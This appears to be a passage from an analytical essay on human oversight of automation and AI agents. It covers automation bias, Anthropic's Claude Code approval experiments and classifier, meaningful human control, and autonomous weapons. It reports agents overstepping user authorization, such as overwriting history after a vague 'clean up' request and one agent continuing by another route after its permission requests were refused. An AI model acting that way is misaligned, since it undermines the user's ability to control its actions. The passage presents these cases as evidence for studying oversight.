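A 2014 meta-analysis tested part of this argument by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions in each one by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to +1 (identical rankings).

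| As automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload the person reports | 12 | −0.24 |
| The person's awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

People with more automation performed better while it worked but worse when it failed. The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also help choose the action. In those experiments, the correlation (tau) between the degree of automation and performance was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, though not all six measured performance after a breakdown. An approval prompt falls on the riskier side of this boundary, because the machine has chosen the action before the person sees it.

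Most of the participants were students in simulations. Tau measures only how consistent a ranking is, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how many more errors to expect. Taking over a failed system is also a different task from refusing a bad proposal. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in complex workplaces, because they hold that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable.

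### When a person and an AI decide together

A newer meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers situations closer to human approval of a machine's actions. In more than 95 percent of the combined human-AI systems it examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The meta-analysis collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

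The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended mainly on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

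One experiment in the collection shows both effects with the same interface and participant pool. The AI was right 73 percent of the time in two tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people must have changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, by about four in every hundred. With the birds, they corrected far more answers than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. On average, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

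If this holds for approval, a reviewer becomes less useful as the machine improves, and may eventually do harm. But these experiments mostly measured average performance, while people who require approval often care more about preventing a few terrible mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly refuses ten harmless commands but stops one that would have wiped a database makes the system less accurate, but may still be worth having. The results also varied greatly between experiments, all of which predate today's AI agents.

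### Automation bias

One explanation for these losses is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or proposal without adequate checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong dose a program suggests. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the program gave no warning. An approval prompt guards mainly against errors of commission, since a reviewer can't refuse an action that the agent never mentions.

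A wrong decision doesn't by itself prove automation bias, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts cases in which someone first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Participants who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. Approval prompts often make refusing more work than approving, since "yes" takes one click while "no" leaves the user to work out what the agent should do instead.

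Automation bias is weaker among people who know the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fit their jobs, and the studies that did find the bias among such experts found much less of it. Several of the others used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Applying laboratory figures directly to surgeons or pilots is therefore risky. The figures may fit ordinary users of AI agents better, because many of them approve commands they don't fully understand.

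### One dangerous command in a coding session

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. It can lead to the same careless approvals as automation bias, even in someone who distrusts the machine. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, so it is a good case for studying this fatigue.

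The 13.6 percent catch rate used earlier comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. That command could not run even if the tester approved it.

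The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands. The company's automated reviewer, which it calls a classifier, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers stopped about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Even the testers' early rate is below the 20 percent needed to make asking a reviewer worthwhile in the example of the $1,000 server command.

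The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 percent. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937, with the classifier alone, to 943.

These figures come from a company that was testing its own product and was about to make the classifier the default for many customers. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files, so a developer whose own work is at risk might check more carefully. Fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17 to 5 percent, because the people who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Still, more motivated reviewers would have to do several times better to close the gap between 143 and 937.

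Records of real use are harder to interpret, but they suggest that fatigue isn't confined to paid testers. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of requests to carry out a single action. That number alone doesn't show carelessness, because if only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task, which suggests that people read and push back when a request is about the direction of the work. But a user may reject a plan just because she prefers another design, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes.

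Some users turn the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handle files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Counting only the prompts that people answer therefore overstates how much they review.

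### What the classifier missed

The classifier did worse in an earlier test on more realistic cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 overreaching actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 9 to 30 percent. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because it came from cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later.

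In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history. The person who gave the instruction would know what she meant, if she was paying attention. Anthropic accepts that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and advises against relying on the classifier alone for high-stakes infrastructure.

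Results from real sessions favour the classifier, though less clearly than the experiment does. Anthropic examined sessions that safety monitoring had already flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had also chosen their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

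### Experienced users watch instead of approving

Clicking "yes" less often doesn't have to mean paying less attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping, and the typical one lasts 45 seconds.)

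The company interprets this as a change of strategy, from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

The reasons for interrupting are a better guide to safety than the number of interruptions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). Another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In these cases people were steering the work, which doesn't show that they would catch a destructive command. An interruption also comes too late if the command runs in a second and its effects are permanent.

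Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The evidence supports it for reversible coding work, where a developer can test the result and restore an earlier version. Anthropic expects that the shift from approving each action to monitoring may be slower or take another form outside software, where it may take an expert to see that the agent made a mistake.

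### When a rule protects a bad system

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring an official to review its output or make the final decision. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people can't reliably do what these rules expect of them, and that weak review can do harm. In his view, the rules legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can point to the official as a safeguard and avoid showing that the algorithm is fit for use. He argues that they also move responsibility from the people who chose the system to the official who works with it.

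Evidence on risk scores supports the claim that review can fail in this way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing an algorithm's score didn't make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. The participants had anchored on the score, though an agency could still have described all their decisions as human.

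Reviewers can also feel in control while stopping few of a machine's mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant under one of three arrangements: approving every action, approving only those that an AI reviewer referred to them, or setting rules in advance. People who set their own rules let through the most overreaching actions, yet all three groups reported high control, so a survey of users would not have revealed a problem with the weakest arrangement.

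Green proposes putting the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it relies on is effective. The public could then review the plan.

The strength of the argument depends on what would happen without the oversight rule. The rule does harm if it keeps a city using a faulty system it would otherwise abandon. But if the city would run the system anyway with nobody checking, even a reviewer who catches one mistake in seven prevents some harm, and people who have been treated unfairly have someone to appeal to. Green can reply that agencies shouldn't get to choose between those two options. That seems right when an agency is deciding whether to buy a system, but it is less useful to someone supervising one that is already running.

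Companies can also cite the same evidence of poor human review as a reason to replace the reviewer with software, as Anthropic did, though Green doesn't draw that conclusion. By Green's standard, they would then need evidence that the software works, preferably from someone other than its maker.

### Conditions under which review works

In recent experiments, the rate at which people caught a machine's mistakes ranged from about one in seven to three in four, depending on the people, the task and what they saw.

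| Experiment | Bad requests | What reviewers saw | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1 per session | A command | 13.6% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies*, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | A plain description | About 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | A short description | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best prompt | 6 of 12 | The user's restriction and the action's consequence | 76% |

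The two results at the bottom come from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which tested how much it helps to give reviewers better information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so a reviewer who sees only the request has little reason to refuse.

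Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts. They approved 55 percent of unsafe requests when they saw a short description, and 43 percent when they saw the exact details of the action. Adding the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps reduced the approval rate to 33 percent. A prompt that presented the same facts as a single statement of what the action would do, linked to the evidence, reduced it to 24 percent.

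Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from organizing them is uncertain, since the plausible range runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The two fullest prompts performed equally on violations that depended on several earlier steps. Half the requests were unsafe, which probably kept people suspicious. Hossain and colleagues expect approving out of habit to become the main danger in real use, where nearly every request is harmless.

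Better information also takes time to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the best one, so a person who answers 100 requests a day would spend about 28 more minutes on them. Few people will do that, which is a good reason to ask for approval less often. Anthropic estimated in a usage study that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible, though the real share may be higher because the estimate came from an AI model that saw only part of each system. If people had to approve only irreversible actions, they would see about eight requests per 1,000 actions and could spend several minutes on each.

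Asking people for approval less often isn't enough by itself to help them catch more mistakes. In the study of 113 people, those who set their own rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40 percent among people asked about every action. Part of the gap arose because some rule-setters had already banned the actions they most disliked, so they were never asked about them. Even counting those bans, rule-setters stopped only about 40 percent of all overreaching actions, a smaller share than people asked about every action.

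Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, and their refusals have to have an effect. One of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had turned down several permission requests, but the agent continued by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether refusals still limited what the agent did. Someone in that position may reasonably stop refusing. An employee whose manager complains about every delay may do the same, even if the agent stops when refused.

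Finally, the reviewer needs grounds for judgment that don't come from the machine. Experts have them from experience, which may be why people did so well with the birds. Designers can also provide them by having reviewers make their own decision before they see the machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people are then less uncritical in relying on an AI. Deciding first uses up most of the time the machine would have saved, so it makes sense mainly for grave decisions.

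Most of these conditions held when Stanislav Petrov dismissed the Soviet nuclear alarm of September 26, 1983. He was on duty at an early-warning centre when its satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

Petrov had minutes to think, and he hadn't already dealt with dozens of alarms that night. He had no authority over a launch, but he could report his own judgment instead of passing on the computer's warning. Most importantly, he had reasons to doubt the machine that didn't depend on its display. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new and imperfect, and ground radar showed nothing.

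The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none of these advantages, so it would be unfair to conclude that Petrov was simply a better reviewer. We also can't tell from one success how often an officer in his position would have been right. Petrov later said he had thought the odds that he was right were about even.

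## Responsibility and meaningful human control

Requiring human approval gives a person the chance to stop a bad action and helps settle who is responsible if the action goes ahead. When a machine acts without approval and harms someone, it can be unclear whether anyone can fairly be blamed. Several philosophers therefore argue that a machine may act alone only if some person could fairly be held responsible for what it does.

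### The responsibility gap

People traditionally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this becomes unfair once machines learn from experience, because their makers and operators can no longer predict what they will do. He thought it unrealistic to give such machines up, which left society with harms that traditional ideas of responsibility could not assign to anyone. The argument has three steps:

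1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an event only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control over a learning machine's particular act, or enough foresight of it.
3. So if that act does harm, nobody can fairly answer for it.

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot learns its own routes and starts using a ramp because it is the quickest way to the wards. One day the robot speeds down the ramp and breaks a visitor's leg. The programmer wrote the learning method but never programmed the robot to use the ramp. The manager who bought the robot had never seen it go that way, and the nurse who sent it off chose only the ward.

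Robert Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He rejected blaming the programmer or the commanding officer, because they can't determine whom the weapon will attack. He also rejected blaming the machine, because punishing something that can't suffer is pointless. Since he held that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

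The claim that responsibility requires control is too simple. A driver who is too drunk to steer has little control when he hits someone, but we blame him because he chose to drink before driving. Strict liability laws also make some people pay for harm they could not have prevented. Defenders of the gap can accept both points. The drunk driver had control earlier, and critics must still show that someone at the hospital did too. Someone can also owe compensation for the visitor's leg without deserving blame for the injury, and criminal guilt usually requires knowledge or intention.

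A better objection is that someone decided to deploy the machine. If the hospital manager knows that about one trip in 10,000 ends in a collision and authorizes 50,000 trips, she should expect about five collisions. She can't predict which trips will end in one, but she could set a speed limit or close the ramp. The owner of an aggressive dog is in much the same position, since he can be responsible for a bite without having known which guest the dog would bite.

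This objection is weaker when a machine fails in a way that nobody imagined. Responsibility then depends on whether the people who built and bought it tested it carefully enough. If they did, perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a properly tested drug turns out to have a very rare side effect. The gap may also be partial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Matthias's claim as a matter of degree, with people less responsible the less they are able to control the technology or intervene.

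Even if no individual had enough control, a group might have. The programmers, the hospital and its safety inspector could have prevented the accident together. The company can also explain what happened, pay the visitor and change the design, even if none of its employees did anything seriously wrong. For self-driving cars, the philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest that drivers share responsibility collectively, which could justify a compulsory tax or insurance. Such a scheme compensates victims, but it charges careful and careless drivers alike and doesn't give any particular person a reason to prevent the next accident.

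A different objection to Sparrow's moral premise is that if an autonomous weapon killed far fewer civilians than human soldiers would, refusing to use it would mean more civilian deaths for the sake of having someone to blame. The best reply is that responsibility also matters before anyone dies, because people who expect to be held responsible for a machine have a reason to limit what it does. This preventive purpose is central to the idea of meaningful human control.

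### From a campaign phrase to a theory

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group. In 2013, Moyes called on the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons and argued that efforts to prohibit fully autonomous ones should centre on defining meaningful human control over "individual attacks". The group said little at first about what this control would involve.

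*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reports that a 2016 paper by Roff and Moyes called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for its users, timely human action and a standard of accountability. These demands are sensible, but they don't specify how much of each is enough. This vagueness probably helped the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, because governments with very different plans could all support it.

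*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the most influential attempt to define meaningful human control. It begins with ways a person in the loop can lack control. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light goes on helps cause the attack but may have no information with which to judge it. Another soldier may have the information but misunderstand what the weapon can do, or be unable to react properly under pressure.

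Their theory builds on *guidance control*, an idea that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in 1998 to explain when people are responsible for ordinary actions. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible even if their actions have causes that science could fully describe. On their account, you have guidance control over an action if the process that led to it meets two conditions:

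- **It responds to reasons.** In a broad enough range of situations, the process would recognize a strong reason to act differently and lead you to act on it. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may know that he should go outside to help an injured neighbour and still be unable to do it.
- **It is your own.** You see that your choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame you for them, and you base these beliefs on evidence. Someone who has been brainwashed may act for reasons, but they are another person's.

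You can also be responsible for a process you can't predict. If you decide an important matter by tossing a coin, you are still responsible for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from a person's mind to everything people act through, including machines, interfaces and other people. They turn the requirement to respond to reasons into a condition called *tracking*, and the requirement of ownership into one called *tracing*.

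### Tracking and tracing

A system satisfies the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. For example, an army's system would have to detect children near a target, and call off the attack if their presence gave the commander a reason to do so.

A system can produce good results without tracking anything relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly by detecting snow, since most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. To check tracking, we therefore have to consider what the system would do if the facts were different. They borrow this test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which you know something only if you wouldn't believe it if it were false. A system may still make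 some mistakes, but people have to decide how many are acceptable for each purpose.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the same person both understand a weapon's limits and accept a duty to act on them. A weapon's programmers might know its limits well but assume that commanders will decide when it is safe to use. The commanders might accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together, the two groups know everything necessary, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still find a responsibility gap because no single person meets both conditions.

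This makes their theory stricter than the idea of collective responsibility. Even if an army compensated the victims and reformed its training, the weapon would still have been outside meaningful human control. The strictness seems justified as a design rule, since a person who both knows about a danger and feels responsible for it is more likely to prevent harm. The rule is harder to apply to very complex systems, which perhaps no single person understands well.

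Under tracing, people also have duties before anything goes wrong. Pilots usually defer to an automatic system that steers them away from other aircraft, but they should check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Pilots can't inspect every component, so designers have a duty to make such checks possible. If a pilot does everything right and the system still prevents a safe response, responsibility may trace back to its designers or inspectors.

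### An approval that fails and an unwatched machine that passes

In a hypothetical housing office, an AI agent tidies the waiting list. Every Friday it shows a clerk the message "Close 40 inactive applications?" and she clicks "approve". The agent counts an application as inactive if the applicant hasn't logged in for 90 days. One of the 40 applicants has spent those months in hospital and still needs a home.

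The office wants to close applications from people who no longer want housing. If an applicant were ill instead of uninterested, the agent would still propose closing the application, and the clerk would still approve it because her screen shows nothing about illness. Even a conscientious clerk therefore doesn't make the decisions track the office's reason for closing applications.

The system also fails the tracing condition. The clerk knows people may blame her for a wrongful closure, but nobody has told her about the 90-day rule. The engineer who wrote the rule knows its weakness but believes the clerk checks each case. The office manager knows neither how the agent works nor how little the clerk sees. The clerk is in the loop under the silence test because nothing happens until she clicks, but the system is not under meaningful human control.

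In a hypothetical warehouse, a robot moves pallets all night with nobody watching. A locked fence surrounds its work area, and opening the gate cuts the power to its motors. The robot does not move pallets that exceed its weight limit. An engineer has tested these protections, decides when the robot may run, and accepts that she must answer for any injury.

The relevant reasons are to move the goods and not to hurt anyone. The robot would stop if a person opened the gate, and it would leave any pallet that was too heavy. It doesn't need to understand human safety, because the fence prevents most of the situations in which that understanding would matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. Tracing holds as long as the engineer knows the robot's limits and accepts her role.

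That control can disappear without any change to the robot. Workers might wedge the gate open and tape over its sensor, or the engineer might leave and her successor never learn why the fence matters. Meaningful control therefore needs maintenance, even when nobody has to supervise individual actions.

### Whose reasons should a machine follow?

Reasons rarely conflict in the warehouse, but they often do for a car on a public road. Its driver wants to get home quickly, its manufacturer wants to avoid lawsuits, and other people want to cross the street safely. The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count.

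Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest ordering reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. A driver's intention to steer right is *proximal*, because it is simple and comes right before the turn. Her plan to get home and her wish to sleep well and do good work tomorrow are more *distal*. Traffic laws and a society's values are more distal still. According to Calvert, distal reasons explain why a system adopts a strategy, and proximal reasons describe how it carries the strategy out.

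The ordering helps explain a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road and drove into it. Autopilot was meant to assist a driver who stayed alert and ready to take over.

| Reason | Whose reason | Did the car respond to it? |
|---|---|---|
| To brake now | The driver's | It would have if he had pressed the pedal |
| To let the car steer | The driver's | Yes |
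| To arrive safely | The driver's | No, because it missed the lorry and kept going while he was inattentive |
| To protect other road users | Society's | No, for the same reasons |

If control only requires that a car respond to the pedals and steering wheel, the driver was in control of the Tesla. But the car didn't respond to his broader wish to survive the trip. It could have done that by detecting that he wasn't reacting to its warnings and slowing to a stop. Making a car more automated can therefore sometimes bring it under more meaningful human control.

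Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketch a simple rule under which a car follows the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. Such a car would not exceed the speed limit however hard its driver pressed the pedal. They acknowledge that other designers might give the driver more freedom. Designers and lawmakers can use the scale to see where reasons conflict, but they still have to decide which reason prevails.

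The philosopher Veluwenkamp argues that this work confuses two kinds of reason. A *motivating* reason is what moves someone to act, such as a belief combined with a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If you take an umbrella because you wrongly believe it will rain, you have a motivating reason but no normative one. The intentions and plans on the proximity scale are closer to motivating reasons, and people can be mistaken about them.

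Veluwenkamp thinks tracking should concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. A person with an overwhelming addiction acts on motivating reasons all the time, but Fischer and Ravizza would say he lacks control because he can't respond to the good reasons he has to stop.

This creates a problem for using tracking to find out who is responsible. Many moral theories hold that normative reasons are the same for everyone. According to classical utilitarianism, for example, if braking would prevent suffering, the driver, the designer and the regulator all have that reason for the car to brake. Showing that the car tracks the reason therefore doesn't identify which of them is responsible.

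Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Supporters of the theory could reject those moral theories, which would be a major commitment for a theory of machine control. They could require machines to track motivating reasons instead, but would then need a new justification, since the theory of guidance control would no longer support their view. Or they could use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, which Veluwenkamp finds most plausible.

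It seems right to use tracking to help establish whether the system behaves well, and tracing to identify who answers for it. This would also change one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's more surprising conclusions. They consider a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack and gets exactly the result she wants. They say the weapon satisfies tracking because it responds to her reasons, however bad. If tracking concerns normative reasons, the weapon fails tracking because it does not respond to the strong moral reasons against the attack. The commander is still plainly responsible, because the attack traces back to her.

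In practice, machines have no direct access to normative reasons. Designers have to build in their own beliefs about what matters, which can be as wrong as the user's. Suppose a car won't take a road that its map lists as closed, but the driver can see that the road has reopened. The car responds poorly to her reasons because someone else was mistaken about the facts. A good system therefore needs a way for people to challenge the information it acts on.

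### Can engineers build to this standard?

Calvert tries to turn the theory into guidance for any autonomous system. After reviewing work on weapons, cars and healthcare, Calvert sets out nine principles:

- Distinguish people close to the machine's operation from those further away, such as regulators.
- Satisfy the tracing condition.
- Satisfy the tracking condition.
- Consider the whole system, including its users and surroundings.
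- Apply the theory both when designing a system and when evaluating it.
- Keep improving the system and the people who use it.
- Involve a broad range of affected groups.
- Make clear how people and machines share or hand over control.
- Build in backups for when something fails.

A team would first map the people and organizations that influence a machine. Its user and any remote supervisor are closest to it, followed by its designers, the people who train users, and its physical surroundings. Government, regulators and the wider society are further away. The team would then ask how each group can control the machine, what it knows, and how it could correct problems. In the housing office, such a map might have shown that the engineer and the clerk were each relying on the other.

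The framework is much weaker on tracking. Calvert excludes from the paper's scope the technical design needed to make a machine respond to human reasons, which is probably the hardest engineering problem in the theory. Two of the nine principles only restate the conditions that engineers wanted to make concrete. The framework also doesn't set a score or threshold at which a system passes. Calvert mentions a method for scoring tracing in automated driving, but expects such measures to depend heavily on the field.

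In the healthcare example, a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis would have to specify whether physicians, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible. The system would alert physicians when its confidence is low, and they would have to approve each diagnosis before treatment. Those precautions are reasonable, but the theory was supposed to examine whether safeguards like required approval give people meaningful control. The hospital would still have to find out what physicians see, whether they understand the system's weaknesses and whether their objections change anything. At present the framework is more useful as a checklist for finding gaps than as a specification that a machine could pass or fail.

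### Wood's case for weapons that nobody supervises

If control can come from design and planning, people may be able to control a weapon they can't recall. Wood defends this view for weapons that select and attack targets without human oversight after launch, arguing that a person can have meaningful control over each attack without watching it.

Wood begins with weapons that most people already accept. Nobody can steer an artillery shell after firing it, and a soldier who throws a grenade can't choose where each fragment goes. Many missile defences also have to work without waiting for a person. A rule that demanded direct human control over every attack would forbid many of these weapons, and Wood calls it a ban in disguise.

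People can instead exert control before launch. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can restrict it in several ways:

- They can limit the hardware. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away.
- They can restrict the time and place, for example by using the weapon at night and away from farms and building sites.
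- They can narrow the targeting rules, by requiring several sensors to agree or by loading a list of markings it must never attack.

Wood says a weapon *extends the commander's will* if she understands it well enough to foresee what it will do and uses such limits to keep it close to her intentions. Suppose she sends it to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map. She has decided what it should attack, even though she didn't select each vehicle. If it still hits a bulldozer, she took a risk with a weapon she controlled, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building where civilians might be.

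Wood contrasts this with systems to which people *offload their will*. An officer may approve every strike but accept whatever targets a computer recommends. The commander of the anti-tank weapon may have decided more than he did, even though he is in the loop and she is not.

Wood also rejects the tracking condition. A thermostat doesn't take into account that a visiting colleague will fall ill in a cold room, but its owner still controls the temperature, and the failure is hers if she forgets to turn it up. He argues that weapons don't have to recognize moral reasons either, because international law places that duty on people.

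This objection only partly succeeds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracking to the whole system of people and machines, so the thermostat needn't respond to the colleague's illness if its owner will. When she forgets, the combined system fails to respond to a relevant reason. Wood would call this the negligent use of a device under her control, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could call it a failure of meaningful control. She can be held responsible on either view, but the implications for design may differ, because a designer who cares about tracking would have a reason to add a reminder.

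The two sides disagree less about responsibility than they seem to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require someone to be present at the moment of attack. In 2018 they doubted that commanders would understand autonomous weapons well enough, because a general would have to judge, among other things, a weapon's accuracy, its resistance to hacking, its ability to comply with the law in that place and the training of its operators. Wood also makes competence a condition. By his standard, the officer whose order led a Patriot battery to shoot down an F/A-18 in 2003 was not extending his will, because he didn't realize that readying a launcher would make it fire.

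Wood's argument is harder to defend when a weapon operates for longer. Suppose a civilian bulldozer enters the target area at random, on average once every 100 hours. The chance that one arrives during a 15-minute mission is about 0.25 percent, but during a 24-hour mission it is about 21 percent. Enemy soldiers may also surrender after launch, and a tank whose crew is surrendering can look and sound the same to the weapon's sensors as one whose crew is still fighting. Wood says that users need to take more precautions as the delay between launch and attack grows. But the only adequate precaution against some changes may be a way to call the weapon off, or a mission short enough to make those changes very unlikely.

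His argument also works best when a weapon's weaknesses are simple. A commander who knows that a weapon mistakes bulldozers for tanks can avoid using it near bulldozers. She can't plan around an error that nobody has discovered, such as an image classifier reacting to snow. This brings back Matthias's worry about foresight. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, but software that stopped learning before launch can still fail in unexpected ways. He replies that using an unpredictable weapon may violate the legal duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, even though a human still controls it. But then we learn little about whether a commander may use a weapon by establishing that she controls it.

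Wood accepts much of this. He says he is only answering the objection that nobody controls such weapons, not making a general case for using them. His answer succeeds for short missions in well-understood places, with weapons whose faults the commander knows. It doesn't address the objection that a machine should never make such a decision, however well people control it. He also assumes that militaries act in good faith, so his argument offers little reassurance about those that don't.

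The distinction between extending and offloading one's will is harder to apply than his examples suggest. The commander may have chosen that square of the map because a computer recommended it. Her weapon would then do what she intended, but she would have contributed little to forming that intention.

### The moral crumple zone

A responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame. Organizations can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had very little control, often the operator nearest to the machine when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

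In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's warning came too late for the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to respond. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Vasquez had been distracted by her phone. Her lawyers disputed the claim that she had been watching a television show on it.

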